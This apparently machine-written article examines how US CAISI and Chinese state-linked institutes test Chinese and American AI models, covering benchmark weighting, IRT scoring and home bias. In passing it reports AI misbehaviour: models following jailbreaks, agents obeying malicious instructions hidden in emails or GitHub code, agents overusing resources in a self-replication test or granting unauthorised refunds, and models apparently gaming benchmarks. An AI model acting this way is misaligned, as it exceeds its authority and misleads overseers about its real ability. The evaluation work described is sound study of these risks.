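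CAISI didn't publish a matching test of American official narratives, though American models may well be slanted too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal workings of different models and found patterns associated with agreement with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. It also found a pattern for American exceptionalism in a Llama model from the American company Meta. Waight notes that xAI admitted that a change to Grok had steered it toward a particular political topic.

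An American version of the test would be harder to write, because American officials contradict each other in public and the official position changes with the administration. Still, historians from a third country could list misleading claims by each government, and CAISI could score every model on both lists.

### From the findings to the Secretary's statement

CAISI's researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review. They wrote that the spread of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, and NIST kept the word "may" in its announcement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was much less careful, calling the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and describing DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". The second description is fair for Cybench, where V3.1 scored 40%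 and GPT-5 scored 73.5%, but not for MMLU-Pro.

NIST's announcement goes too far in listing adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. According to Ticong, V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a model marketplace, about 25% more than the American open-weight model gpt-oss in its first month. But the figures in the Kimi evaluation imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, so which developer was ahead depends on the measure. NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but R1 only came out that month, so the growth started from a low base.

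The results reached Congress quickly. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood cited the evaluation in support of banning DeepSeek from government devices.

### What a critic got right and wrong

Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, one of the harshest responses, calls the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford has a stake in the matter because he makes AI models without the usual safeguards, and rules against poorly safeguarded open-weight models could affect his work, but several of his objections are good.

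He points out that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. Using DeepSeek's app sends data to servers in China, while running the weights on one's own computer sends nothing. He accuses NIST of blurring this distinction, and Lutnick's remark about relying on foreign AI does blur it. Running the model on a company's own server keeps data from going to China, but an agent there can still obey malicious instructions hidden in an email.

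Hartford also complains that CAISI used private benchmarks, which nobody else can reproduce, and didn't test American models for American bias. Both complaints are fair, although keeping the tasks private stops developers from training on them. CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, contrary to Hartford's claim, though he could fairly have asked for more than one. He also argues that DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak because the company spent less on safety training. That may explain the poor score, but it doesn't cast doubt on it.

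CAISI's security results are more credible than its cost and political comparisons. For both headline figures, it used the DeepSeek model that resisted attacks best, whereas a tester looking for the worst numbers would have chosen a weaker one. Outsiders can also download the same weights and try a common jailbreak. Most importantly, the jailbreaking gap is too large to explain easily by biased grading. A slanted grader might turn 10% into 15%, but it's hard to see how one could turn 8% into 94% without anyone noticing.

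### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI, published a much shorter evaluation on December 12. The evaluation kept the tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, as well as the political questions and adoption figures, but gave no results for cost, agent hijacking or jailbreaking.

The tone is also much calmer, with no statement from the Secretary and no talk of adversaries. CAISI calls Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, says it improves on the best earlier open-weight models, and sees it as a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI sector.

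CAISI's summary understates how well Kimi did on some benchmarks. It describes Kimi as "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, in particular in cybersecurity and mathematics. But Kimi's largest gain on any benchmark was in cybersecurity, almost 14 points on CVE-Bench, though it didn't improve on Cybench. It gained about seven points on each of the mathematics benchmarks. The summary doesn't mention that Kimi had the highest score of any model on SMT 2025, including GPT-5, though its lead was only 1.3 points and could easily be luck. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, Kimi and Opus 4 are practically tied, at 72.6 and 72.8, while GPT-5 is well ahead at 81.3.

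The choice of American models may have helped Kimi. CAISI reused GPT-5 and Opus 4, which it by then called "older models", so the newest American models may have had a larger lead than the table shows. Reusing the same two models also let CAISI compare Kimi directly with DeepSeek.

CAISI expanded the political test to four languages and added questions and narratives, so the new scores aren't comparable with those from September. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in Chinese, a rate similar to R1-0528's. It agreed with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. GPT-5 was the only American model in this comparison. CAISI calls the results "censorship", although the score measures how often a model agrees with talking points, not how often it refuses to answer.

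The difference between Kimi's scores in different languages is better evidence than the fourfold ratio from September, because a grader who disliked Chinese models would mark Kimi down in every language. The grader could still have been stricter with Chinese text. NewsGuard's results also suggest that many chatbots are more likely to repeat Beijing's claims when used in Mandarin, so Kimi's score in Chinese may partly reflect what the Chinese internet contains rather than anything Moonshot did on purpose.

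Readers of the Kimi evaluation can't tell whether Kimi resisted attacks better than DeepSeek's models had, or whether it was cheaper than GPT-5-mini. CAISI may have lacked the time or staff to repeat those tests, and it didn't claim to have run them. But three of the most damaging findings about DeepSeek concerned cost and security, and a good result for Kimi on any of the three would have been notable. If CAISI had committed to a fixed set of tests in advance, as CNAS later proposed, readers wouldn't have to wonder why the cost and security tests were missing.

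## The 2026 US tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI did commit to its benchmarks in advance for its next evaluation of a Chinese model, published on May 1, 2026. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April, trailed the American frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which implied a gap of about two months. Both sides could be reporting honest scores, since they used partly different tests.

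### From test scores to months

An average of test scores treats an easy test like a hard one, and it breaks down when some models haven't taken every test. CAISI instead used an approach based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the students are 35 AI models and the questions are the tasks in 16 benchmarks. The formula is:

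p = σ(θ − δ)

In this formula, p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

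The results are easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula, a model with three times another model's odds on one task has three times its odds on every task. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the evaluation, got 1260 points and V4 got 800, a difference of 460:

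10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 therefore had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and 61% of the time on a task that V4 solves 10% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could plausibly be from 11 to 18. That range accounts for luck in the results but not for the choice of benchmarks.

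To convert points into months, CAISI plotted each model's ability against its release date and drew a trend line through each country's best models. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The best American models had therefore improved by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or 57 points a month.

As a rough estimate from this rate, an unfair set-up that lowered V4's chance of solving a typical task from 58% to 50% would add about one month to the reported lag. To turn a true lag of two months into eight, the set-up would have to lower that chance from 88% to 50%, and CAISI's engineers would probably notice a fault that large. The choice of benchmarks, however, can easily have an effect of that size.

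### Six close results and three wide gaps

The table gives the percentage scores from CAISI's evaluation, with the three widest gaps first.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
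| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined IRT score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles. It is "semi-private", meaning that a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI wrote it and keeps it secret. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. V4 averaged 41% on these three tests, and GPT-5.5 averaged 76%.

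On the other six tests, all public, V4 averaged 88%, GPT-5.5 averaged 92%, and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. CAISI's own data on those six tests alone therefore supports DeepSeek's claim to have matched Opus 4.6.

The size of the overall gap depends on how much the three hard tests count. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts three times as much as each mathematics test. Among the nine tests in the table, the three with wide gaps carry half the weight. V4's average score is 20 points below GPT-5.5's with these domain weights, and would be 14 points below if all nine tests counted equally.

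Both ways of weighting are defensible. Weighting domains equally stops three similar mathematics tests from dominating the result, but someone still has to choose the domains, for example by including abstract reasoning and leaving out translation.

The IRT formula also assumes that the gap between two models is the same on every task, which doesn't fit these results well. GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were four to five times V4's on the three hard tests, but only about 1.5 times on SWE-Bench Verified and 1.3 times on FrontierScience, and the two models tied on PUMaC. These ratios are all below 14 partly because each test mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones, which shrinks the difference in overall scores. The eight-month figure is best understood as an average over areas where V4 was much further behind and areas where it had nearly caught up.

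### Tuned models or slanted tests

In the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, the user ollin offered two interpretations of these scores. The first is that DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to public benchmarks, so it does worse on unseen tasks. The second, less charitable interpretation is that the US government is reporting that American models do best on tests that only the US government can run.

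Ollin counted CTF-Archive among the private tests, but CAISI later described it as public. This is a problem for both interpretations, because it means V4 did badly on a public test too, and outsiders who doubt the result can run the test themselves.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, showed almost the same pattern as V4. It was 8 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 37 points behind on PortBench, while V4 was 7 and 34 points behind. A bias against Chinese models can't explain why OpenAI's own small model did so badly on PortBench. A simpler explanation is probably that PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones, while the mathematics tests have become so easy that every model in the table scored at least 90%.

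This doesn't rule out tuning, because OpenAI may also have tuned its small model to public tests. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90% on SWE-Bench Verified in July, so the test still had some room for higher scores and should have separated the models better than it did. One small model is also limited evidence.

Researchers can test for tuning directly by changing the public tasks a little and checking which models' scores fall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this for two newer Chinese models with MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both drops are large, but the altered tasks may be harder, and the comparison included no American models. If American models also fell by 15 points, the result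 would not be evidence of a problem specific to Chinese models.

The same paper reports a more suspicious sign in Kimi K3.1 Pro. While the model worked on 63 tasks from another benchmark, its output on nine of them included what looked like hidden grading rules that weren't in its instructions. The previous version of Kimi did this on only one task.

DeepSeek looks better on outright memorization. The paper examined four Chinese base models (models that have had only the first stage of training) and let them keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE model recited other questions from the same test, with their answers, and reproduced 96% of one programming benchmark this way. When the researchers marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell by 16.6 points and it dropped from first place to last. The base version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller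 relative of V4 Pro, lost only 1.5 points and recited nothing from the main set of GPQA questions. The results therefore don't support a general claim that Chinese models memorize the tests. However, the check covered only the first stage of training, so it could miss memorization from later tuning.

Another approach is to split one benchmark into a public half and a private half of similar difficulty. A model tuned to the public half should do unusually well on it. *GIM* (2026) tried this on 47 model configurations, using a new benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills. The models ranked almost identically on the two halves, with a correlation of about 0.97, and none stood out as doing better on the public half. But developers had presumably had little time to tune their models to the new benchmark, so the result doesn't show that models haven't been tuned to older ones like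 SWE-Bench. CAISI could use the same method by publishing half of PortBench and checking over time whether models start to do better on that half than on the private one.

Private tests written outside the American government would be most useful for checking the second reading. If DeepSeek tunes its models to public tests, V4 should score lower than its public results suggest on everybody's private tests, including Chinese ones. If CAISI's choice of tests favors American models, the shortfall should appear mainly on CAISI's tests. There is a little evidence that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was tuned to public tests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3, whose public coding scores rivaled those of the best American models, performed close to the level of Opus 4.6 on most of LatchBio's biology benchmarks. The model also kept referring to a "grader", even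 when there wasn't one. This evidence is weak because a model can be better at coding than at biology without any tuning to tests.

### What CAISI did to keep the test fair

CAISI reports that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. Committing in advance prevents an evaluator from picking benchmarks according to the results, which is the easiest way to slant a comparison. But readers can't verify the commitment, because the report doesn't point to a dated public list. CAISI could publish such a list without revealing private tasks, by naming PortBench but not its contents. An advance commitment also doesn't help if the original choice was slanted.

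CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the context length, the system prompt and the maximum amount of thinking. To check for faults in its own servers, it reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond. Such faults could lead a tester to publish a very low score for a Chinese model in good faith. According to The Decoder, the research group Epoch AI found that an earlier Chinese model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosting companies and below 40% with others. The causes included cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings.

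GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, though, and two of the three wide gaps are on tests where the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. According to The Decoder, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on one agent benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface for the model and standard ones. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent scores would therefore have been a better check on the results that matter most.

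For the agent tests, CAISI gave every model the same agent program and token budget. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, Costa (2026) cites the evaluation as an example of good combined design because it reports ability, controlled budgets, held-out tasks and cost together. Costa also warns that fixed budgets can understate some models' ability or change their ranking. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer will run out sooner. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Such a model costs more to use, but the extra cost wouldn't matter to a well-funded spy agency.

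V4's score on CTF-Archive is partly an estimate, because CAISI used results from only some of the tasks and filled in the rest with the IRT model. It is V4's only cybersecurity score in the table. Because CAISI's formula assumes that a model is equally far behind on every task, a filled-in score can't show whether V4 is unusually good or bad at certain kinds of hacking. CAISI marks the estimate with a footnote but doesn't say how many tasks V4 attempted.

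There is also some doubt about IRT itself. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of models, tests and estimation methods and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly distributed. CAISI's 35 models are few compared with the number of students who take a typical exam, but its version of IRT is the simplest, with only one number per task, which probably makes it less fragile. A poor estimation method could not erase a 460-point lead, although it might change the estimated lag from eight months to seven or nine.

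This time CAISI used a rule to choose the American model for its cost comparison. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on most tests, so the result shows little sign of home bias. But V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, and with only one American model we can't tell how typical that is. CAISI also left out PortBench because its cost method couldn't handle that benchmark's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of a technical fault in the American model's run.

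### GLM-5.2 and the two safeguard settings

Two months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had released on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains several results that a biased evaluator might have left out.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of the six-month-old GPT-5.2, and its hacking ability was similar to that of the four-month-old Opus 4.6. None of the 31 public agent-hijacking attacks that CAISI tried ever succeeded against it. It also resisted attacks that CAISI's software had tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used jailbreaks, which often made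 its answers less detailed. By contrast, CAISI reported 94% compliance for a DeepSeek model in 2025.

Other results were less favorable. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. It also never refused to help in ten tasks to build working attacks on software when it wasn't told the purpose was malicious. It scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% CAISI had measured for Opus 4.6. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding.

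In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. A tester who didn't use the prompt would have reported a much larger American lead without doing anything dishonest.

The safeguard settings are harder to defend as an even comparison. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models in which the developers had switched off system-level safeguards, such as filters outside the model itself. For the security tests, it used the public versions, with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2, as a downloaded model, ran without such filters in both sets of tests. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

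| | American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Filters off | No filters |
| Security and safeguard tests | Filters on | No filters |

Each setting makes sense for its purpose. In the hacking tests, CAISI wanted to know what the models can do, and with the filters on, an American model might refuse a task it could have solved. In the security tests, CAISI wanted to know what users get. But each setting also gives the American models a better result than the other setting would. Users can't get the version of GPT-5.5 that scored 70.5% on CTF-Archive, and the public version would probably refuse some of those challenges.

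A reader who combines the two sets of results will therefore imagine an American product that is more capable and better protected than any on sale. CAISI clearly discloses the settings in its appendix. It could fix the problem by reporting the American models' capability scores with and without filters, and by testing GLM-5.2 behind a freely available filter, as a careful company might run it.

Part of the drop from an eight-month lag for V4 to a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 may come from a change in the tests. The second assessment added ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability, and dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. CAISI needs to replace old tests as models master them, but a commitment that covers only one report at a time leaves it free to change the tests between reports. It could address this by also publishing each new model's results on the previous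 set of benchmarks.

### Other estimates and who cites them

Several organizations outside both governments have measured the same gap. Epoch AI uses a method similar to CAISI's to combine many benchmarks into an index. Stanford University publishes an annual AI Index, and Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American company Bloomberg, has issued several estimates. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports some of Bloomberg's figures, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives Bloomberg's latest estimate and Stanford's.

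| Estimate | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests | V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford AI Index | Best models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
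| Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models, May 2026 | 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models, June 2026 | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models, after September 2026 | about 3% |

CAISI's estimates fit well with Epoch AI's, which is some evidence against a large home bias. The Stanford and Bloomberg figures look very different, but they are percentages, so they can't be compared with CAISI's estimates in months. On the six public tests in CAISI's evaluation, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by only about 4%, yet CAISI placed it eight months behind. When most models score above 90%, several months of progress may add only two or three points.

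Converting index points into months is also less exact than it looks. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models would equal about seven months of progress, but Epoch AI reports a lag of four months. The frontier may have gained points faster than usual in 2026, so 8 points took less time.

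The choice of index can matter even more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used two indexes to estimate how far Kimi K3 was behind the US frontier in July. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. Scaling01 prefers the second figure because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which also does not adjust for how hard each benchmark is. The first figure may still be more useful to a company that wants a model for those tasks.

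The indexes also show different trends in the American lead. CAISI's chart from May shows it growing, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it staying roughly constant. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out this difference and adds that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

Timing can make any of these numbers misleading. In July, Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at that point. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026). A tester can therefore get a smaller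 gap by measuring right after a Chinese release, or a larger one by waiting for the next American release.

Officials and state media tend to cite the numbers that suit them. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. That range matches CAISI's findings, though Axios doesn't name a source for it. China Daily, a state newspaper, led with Bloomberg's 3% and also cited Stanford's 2.7%. It quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. The business outlet Caixin Global (2026) also presented Stanford's figure as near parity. But American politicians don't always prefer to cite a large lead. The House chairmen cited GLM-5.2's hacking ability as a reason for alarm.

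Both percentages in China Daily come from American institutions, so Chinese home bias can't have produced them. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about which tests to count, and even there they are closer than their headlines. In the same China Daily article, Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, the Chinese state think tank that tests AI products, said Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. CAISI found the same weaknesses with ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive, and Yu had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

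## How Chinese state-affiliated institutions test Chinese and American models

CAICT, the think tank within China's industry ministry that Yu used to head, has much the same conflict of interest as CAISI. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with an alliance of Chinese AI companies. CAICT publishes new results every quarter, making it the most regular of the Chinese safety testers, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

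### CAICT's tests of Chinese models

CAICT's July 2025 results suggest that it was not trying to flatter Chinese companies. It tested 15 models for security risks in coding: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

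A CAICT research report from November 2025 also reports problems with Chinese models. One unnamed reasoning model produced harmful content about three times as often when testers tried to induce it. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories". If those categories include politics, as they usually do under Chinese content rules, then CAICT found R1 insufficiently censored, while CAISI marked DeepSeek's models down for repeating the Communist Party's talking points.

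We still can't tell from these results whether CAICT has a home bias, because every model in the July 2025 round was Chinese. The Chinese agencies' bond ratings have the same problem. If CAICT gives each model ten points too many, it may be lenient with everyone or it may favor Chinese models, and the scores would be the same either way. To distinguish the two, CAICT would have to test foreign models, not just more Chinese ones.

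Even the harsh labels are hard to interpret, because CAICT sets the threshold for medium risk. A tester could label most models risky and still be more lenient than a foreign institute would be.

CAICT usually withholds the names as well. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, it tested nine multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and seven language models against various attacks, but it didn't say publicly which company got which score. Without names, outsiders can't tell which models a foreign institute has also tested, download an open-weight model to check a surprising result, or see whether some Chinese companies get gentler treatment than others.

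The secrecy probably has a practical reason. CAICT relies on the industry alliance to recruit participants, and companies may be less willing to take part if a bad score will appear next to their name.

Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for specific models. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how much more American developers disclose.

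### The 2026 rounds

CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its first round of 2026, with tests in June and July. It tests language models as well as other products, including AI smartphones, development platforms and agents that automate security work. CAICT then gives companies certificates and publicizes the results.

Voluntary registration makes the results harder to generalize, because a company that expects a bad score can stay away. If buyers start to demand CAICT's certificate, CAICT could also come under commercial, rather than patriotic, pressure to let everyone pass, as Chinese rating agencies did with bond issuers.

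In November 2026, CAICT released a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. 钛媒体's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布*, a brief news item, reports that the 26 models gave in to the user 9.4% of the time on average and that the worst did so 25.5% of the time. It doesn't name any of the models. Fourteen had rates above 10%, eleven had rates below 5%, and only one was in between, so the models fall into two fairly distinct groups. The groups might differ by country, company or training method, and a list of names would be enough to find out.

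*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, still in development, that covers concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The Chinese technology site ITBear identifies the organizer as the national industrial information security center, which has invited others to help build the benchmark. If foreign developers or institutes could contribute questions and models, the project would be much more useful for measuring bias than CAICT's domestic rounds.

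### Shanghai AI Laboratory's comparisons

Shanghai AI Laboratory, the government-backed research institution that maintains OpenCompass, tests Chinese and American models side by side and names them publicly. The February 2026 version of its risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), lists eight Chinese models and five American ones, and covers hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The deception experiments mostly study the effects of training models on bad data, so they provide little evidence about how the two countries' models compare.

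The other tests allow a comparison by country. Liu and colleagues give a score for each model, and the table shows the unweighted average for each country. Higher scores mean more risk. The American averages cover GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and the Chinese averages cover six or seven models.

| Test | Chinese average | American average |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking simulated networks (score from 0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
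| Changing another model's opinion (average shift) | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Manipulating another model's vote | 83% | 79% |
| Unsafe behavior learned from past successes | 74% | 54% |
| Unsafe reuse of the model's own tools | 44% | 42% |
| Adopting malicious code from the internet | 90% | 90% |
| Adopting malicious code after a safety reminder | 75% | 24% |

The two countries' models have similar scores on most of these tests, and small differences between the averages mean little. The tool-reuse test has only 25 cases, so one case changes a model's score by four points.

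The difference between the American and Chinese averages for learned behavior comes from one model, Claude. In this test, an agent stores past interactions that earned good feedback and consults them when it faces a new request. An agent that has pleased customers with refunds may start giving refunds it has no authority to give. Claude did not behave unsafely in any of the 40 cases. Without Claude, the American average would be 72%, almost the same as the Chinese one.

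The results for malicious code are much more striking. The agent looks for software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and finds a project containing planted malicious instructions. At first, nearly all the models used the code. After Liu and colleagues added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe, Claude's rate of using the malicious code fell from 86% to 3%, Gemini's from 95% to 3% and GPT-5.2's from 84% to 21%. The rate for GLM-4.7, the best Chinese model, fell only from 93% to 60%, and the rates for Kimi K2 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS hardly changed. Grok was the only American model that did about as badly as the Chinese ones, at 70%.

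With 371 cases per model, these differences are too large to be due to chance. A state-backed Chinese laboratory has therefore published strong evidence that leading American models respond better to a safety warning than Chinese models. The result is consistent with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than American frontier models, although the two tests differ.

In these agent tests, Liu and colleagues used an American model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether an agent had behaved unsafely, which gives the laboratory's staff fewer chances to favor Chinese models. The results don't fit well with a simple bias toward Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of unsafe behavior of any model after the reminder, but the same grader gave it the highest rate before the reminder.

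Chinese models looked better in the self-replication test. An agent runs on a group of servers and must keep the service available while an automatic process keeps shutting down copies of the agent. It counts as overusing resources if it tries to run more than three copies. Averaged over the model settings tested, the overuse rate was 19% for Chinese models and 41% for American ones. The rate for the one European model, from Mistral, was 70%.

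That apparent Chinese advantage may result mainly from the laboratory's choice of models. The test used models from 2025 and earlier, and eight of the ten Chinese settings were Alibaba models with at most 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger Chinese model, overused resources in 80% of runs, the same rate as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because Meta's small Llama models also had rates of zero.

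### The laboratory's choices

The choice of models affects the other comparisons too. The latest report has no DeepSeek model in its main tests, and it uses an ordinary version of Kimi K2 even though Moonshot had released the stronger K2 Thinking in November 2025. It also includes the small Seed-OSS, while three of the four American models in the table were recent flagships or close to it. This selection probably lowers the Chinese average on hacking, where stronger models tend to score higher. Readers could see the lower average as favorable or unfavorable to China, since a low score means a model is both safer and weaker.

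Every model in the hacking test used the same agent program and had the same limits of five attempts per task and 80 or 150 steps. As in CAISI's tests, equal limits can hold back a model that works more slowly.

The hacking results are also inconsistent. According to the text, no model got past an up-to-date firewall, but the table of scores shows one success in three for GPT-5.2, Claude and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, the averages fall to about 0.125 for the Chinese models and 0.164 for the American ones, which narrows the gap by a little over a third. Seed-OSS is described in the text as the worst performer, with a score of 0.075, but Grok scored only 0.012. The text also mentions seven models in one place, while the table has ten. Perhaps the laboratory added some results later and didn't update the text.

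Grok's score also deserves a second look because the model solved just one of the 17 simplest hacking tasks, fewer than a Chinese model with 36 billion parameters. Grok may have refused to help, or there may have been a connection problem. Testers would probably investigate such a score from their own country's flagship model, but Liu and colleagues don't explain it.

Any national slant in the report is more likely to be in the choice of examples than in the numbers. Liu and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to illustrate how badly agents behave after learning from past successes. The example is fair, since GPT-5.2 had the biggest increase in the sales scenario, but it was the second-safest of the eleven models on average across the four scenarios. They call Gemini 2.5 Flash the most alarming model in the self-replication test. They have reasons for that too, since it created the most excess copies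 and rarely completed the task. The report is far less nationalistic than NIST's announcement about DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues also criticize Chinese models by name, and they don't add up the results by country or declare a winner.

The first edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), provides a better test of national bias because it also measured how capable the models were. It covered eight Chinese models, nine American ones and one from Mistral. An American model ranked first on seven of the 11 capability scores and a Chinese model on two, and the two countries tied for first on the other two. OpenAI's o4-mini led both tests of agent skills, which the laboratory ran using Inspect, a testing program that UK AISI had developed. An institution that simply inflated Chinese scores would be unlikely to publish these results.

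The same edition sorted the models into zones: green for manageable risk, yellow for models that need stronger safeguards, and red for those whose development or deployment should stop. No model from either country reached the red zone. That result suited every developer, including the Chinese ones, and it depends on where the laboratory set its thresholds. Thresholds that are too lenient wouldn't formally favor either country, but they could still protect a domestic industry from regulation.

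### Evaluators further from the government

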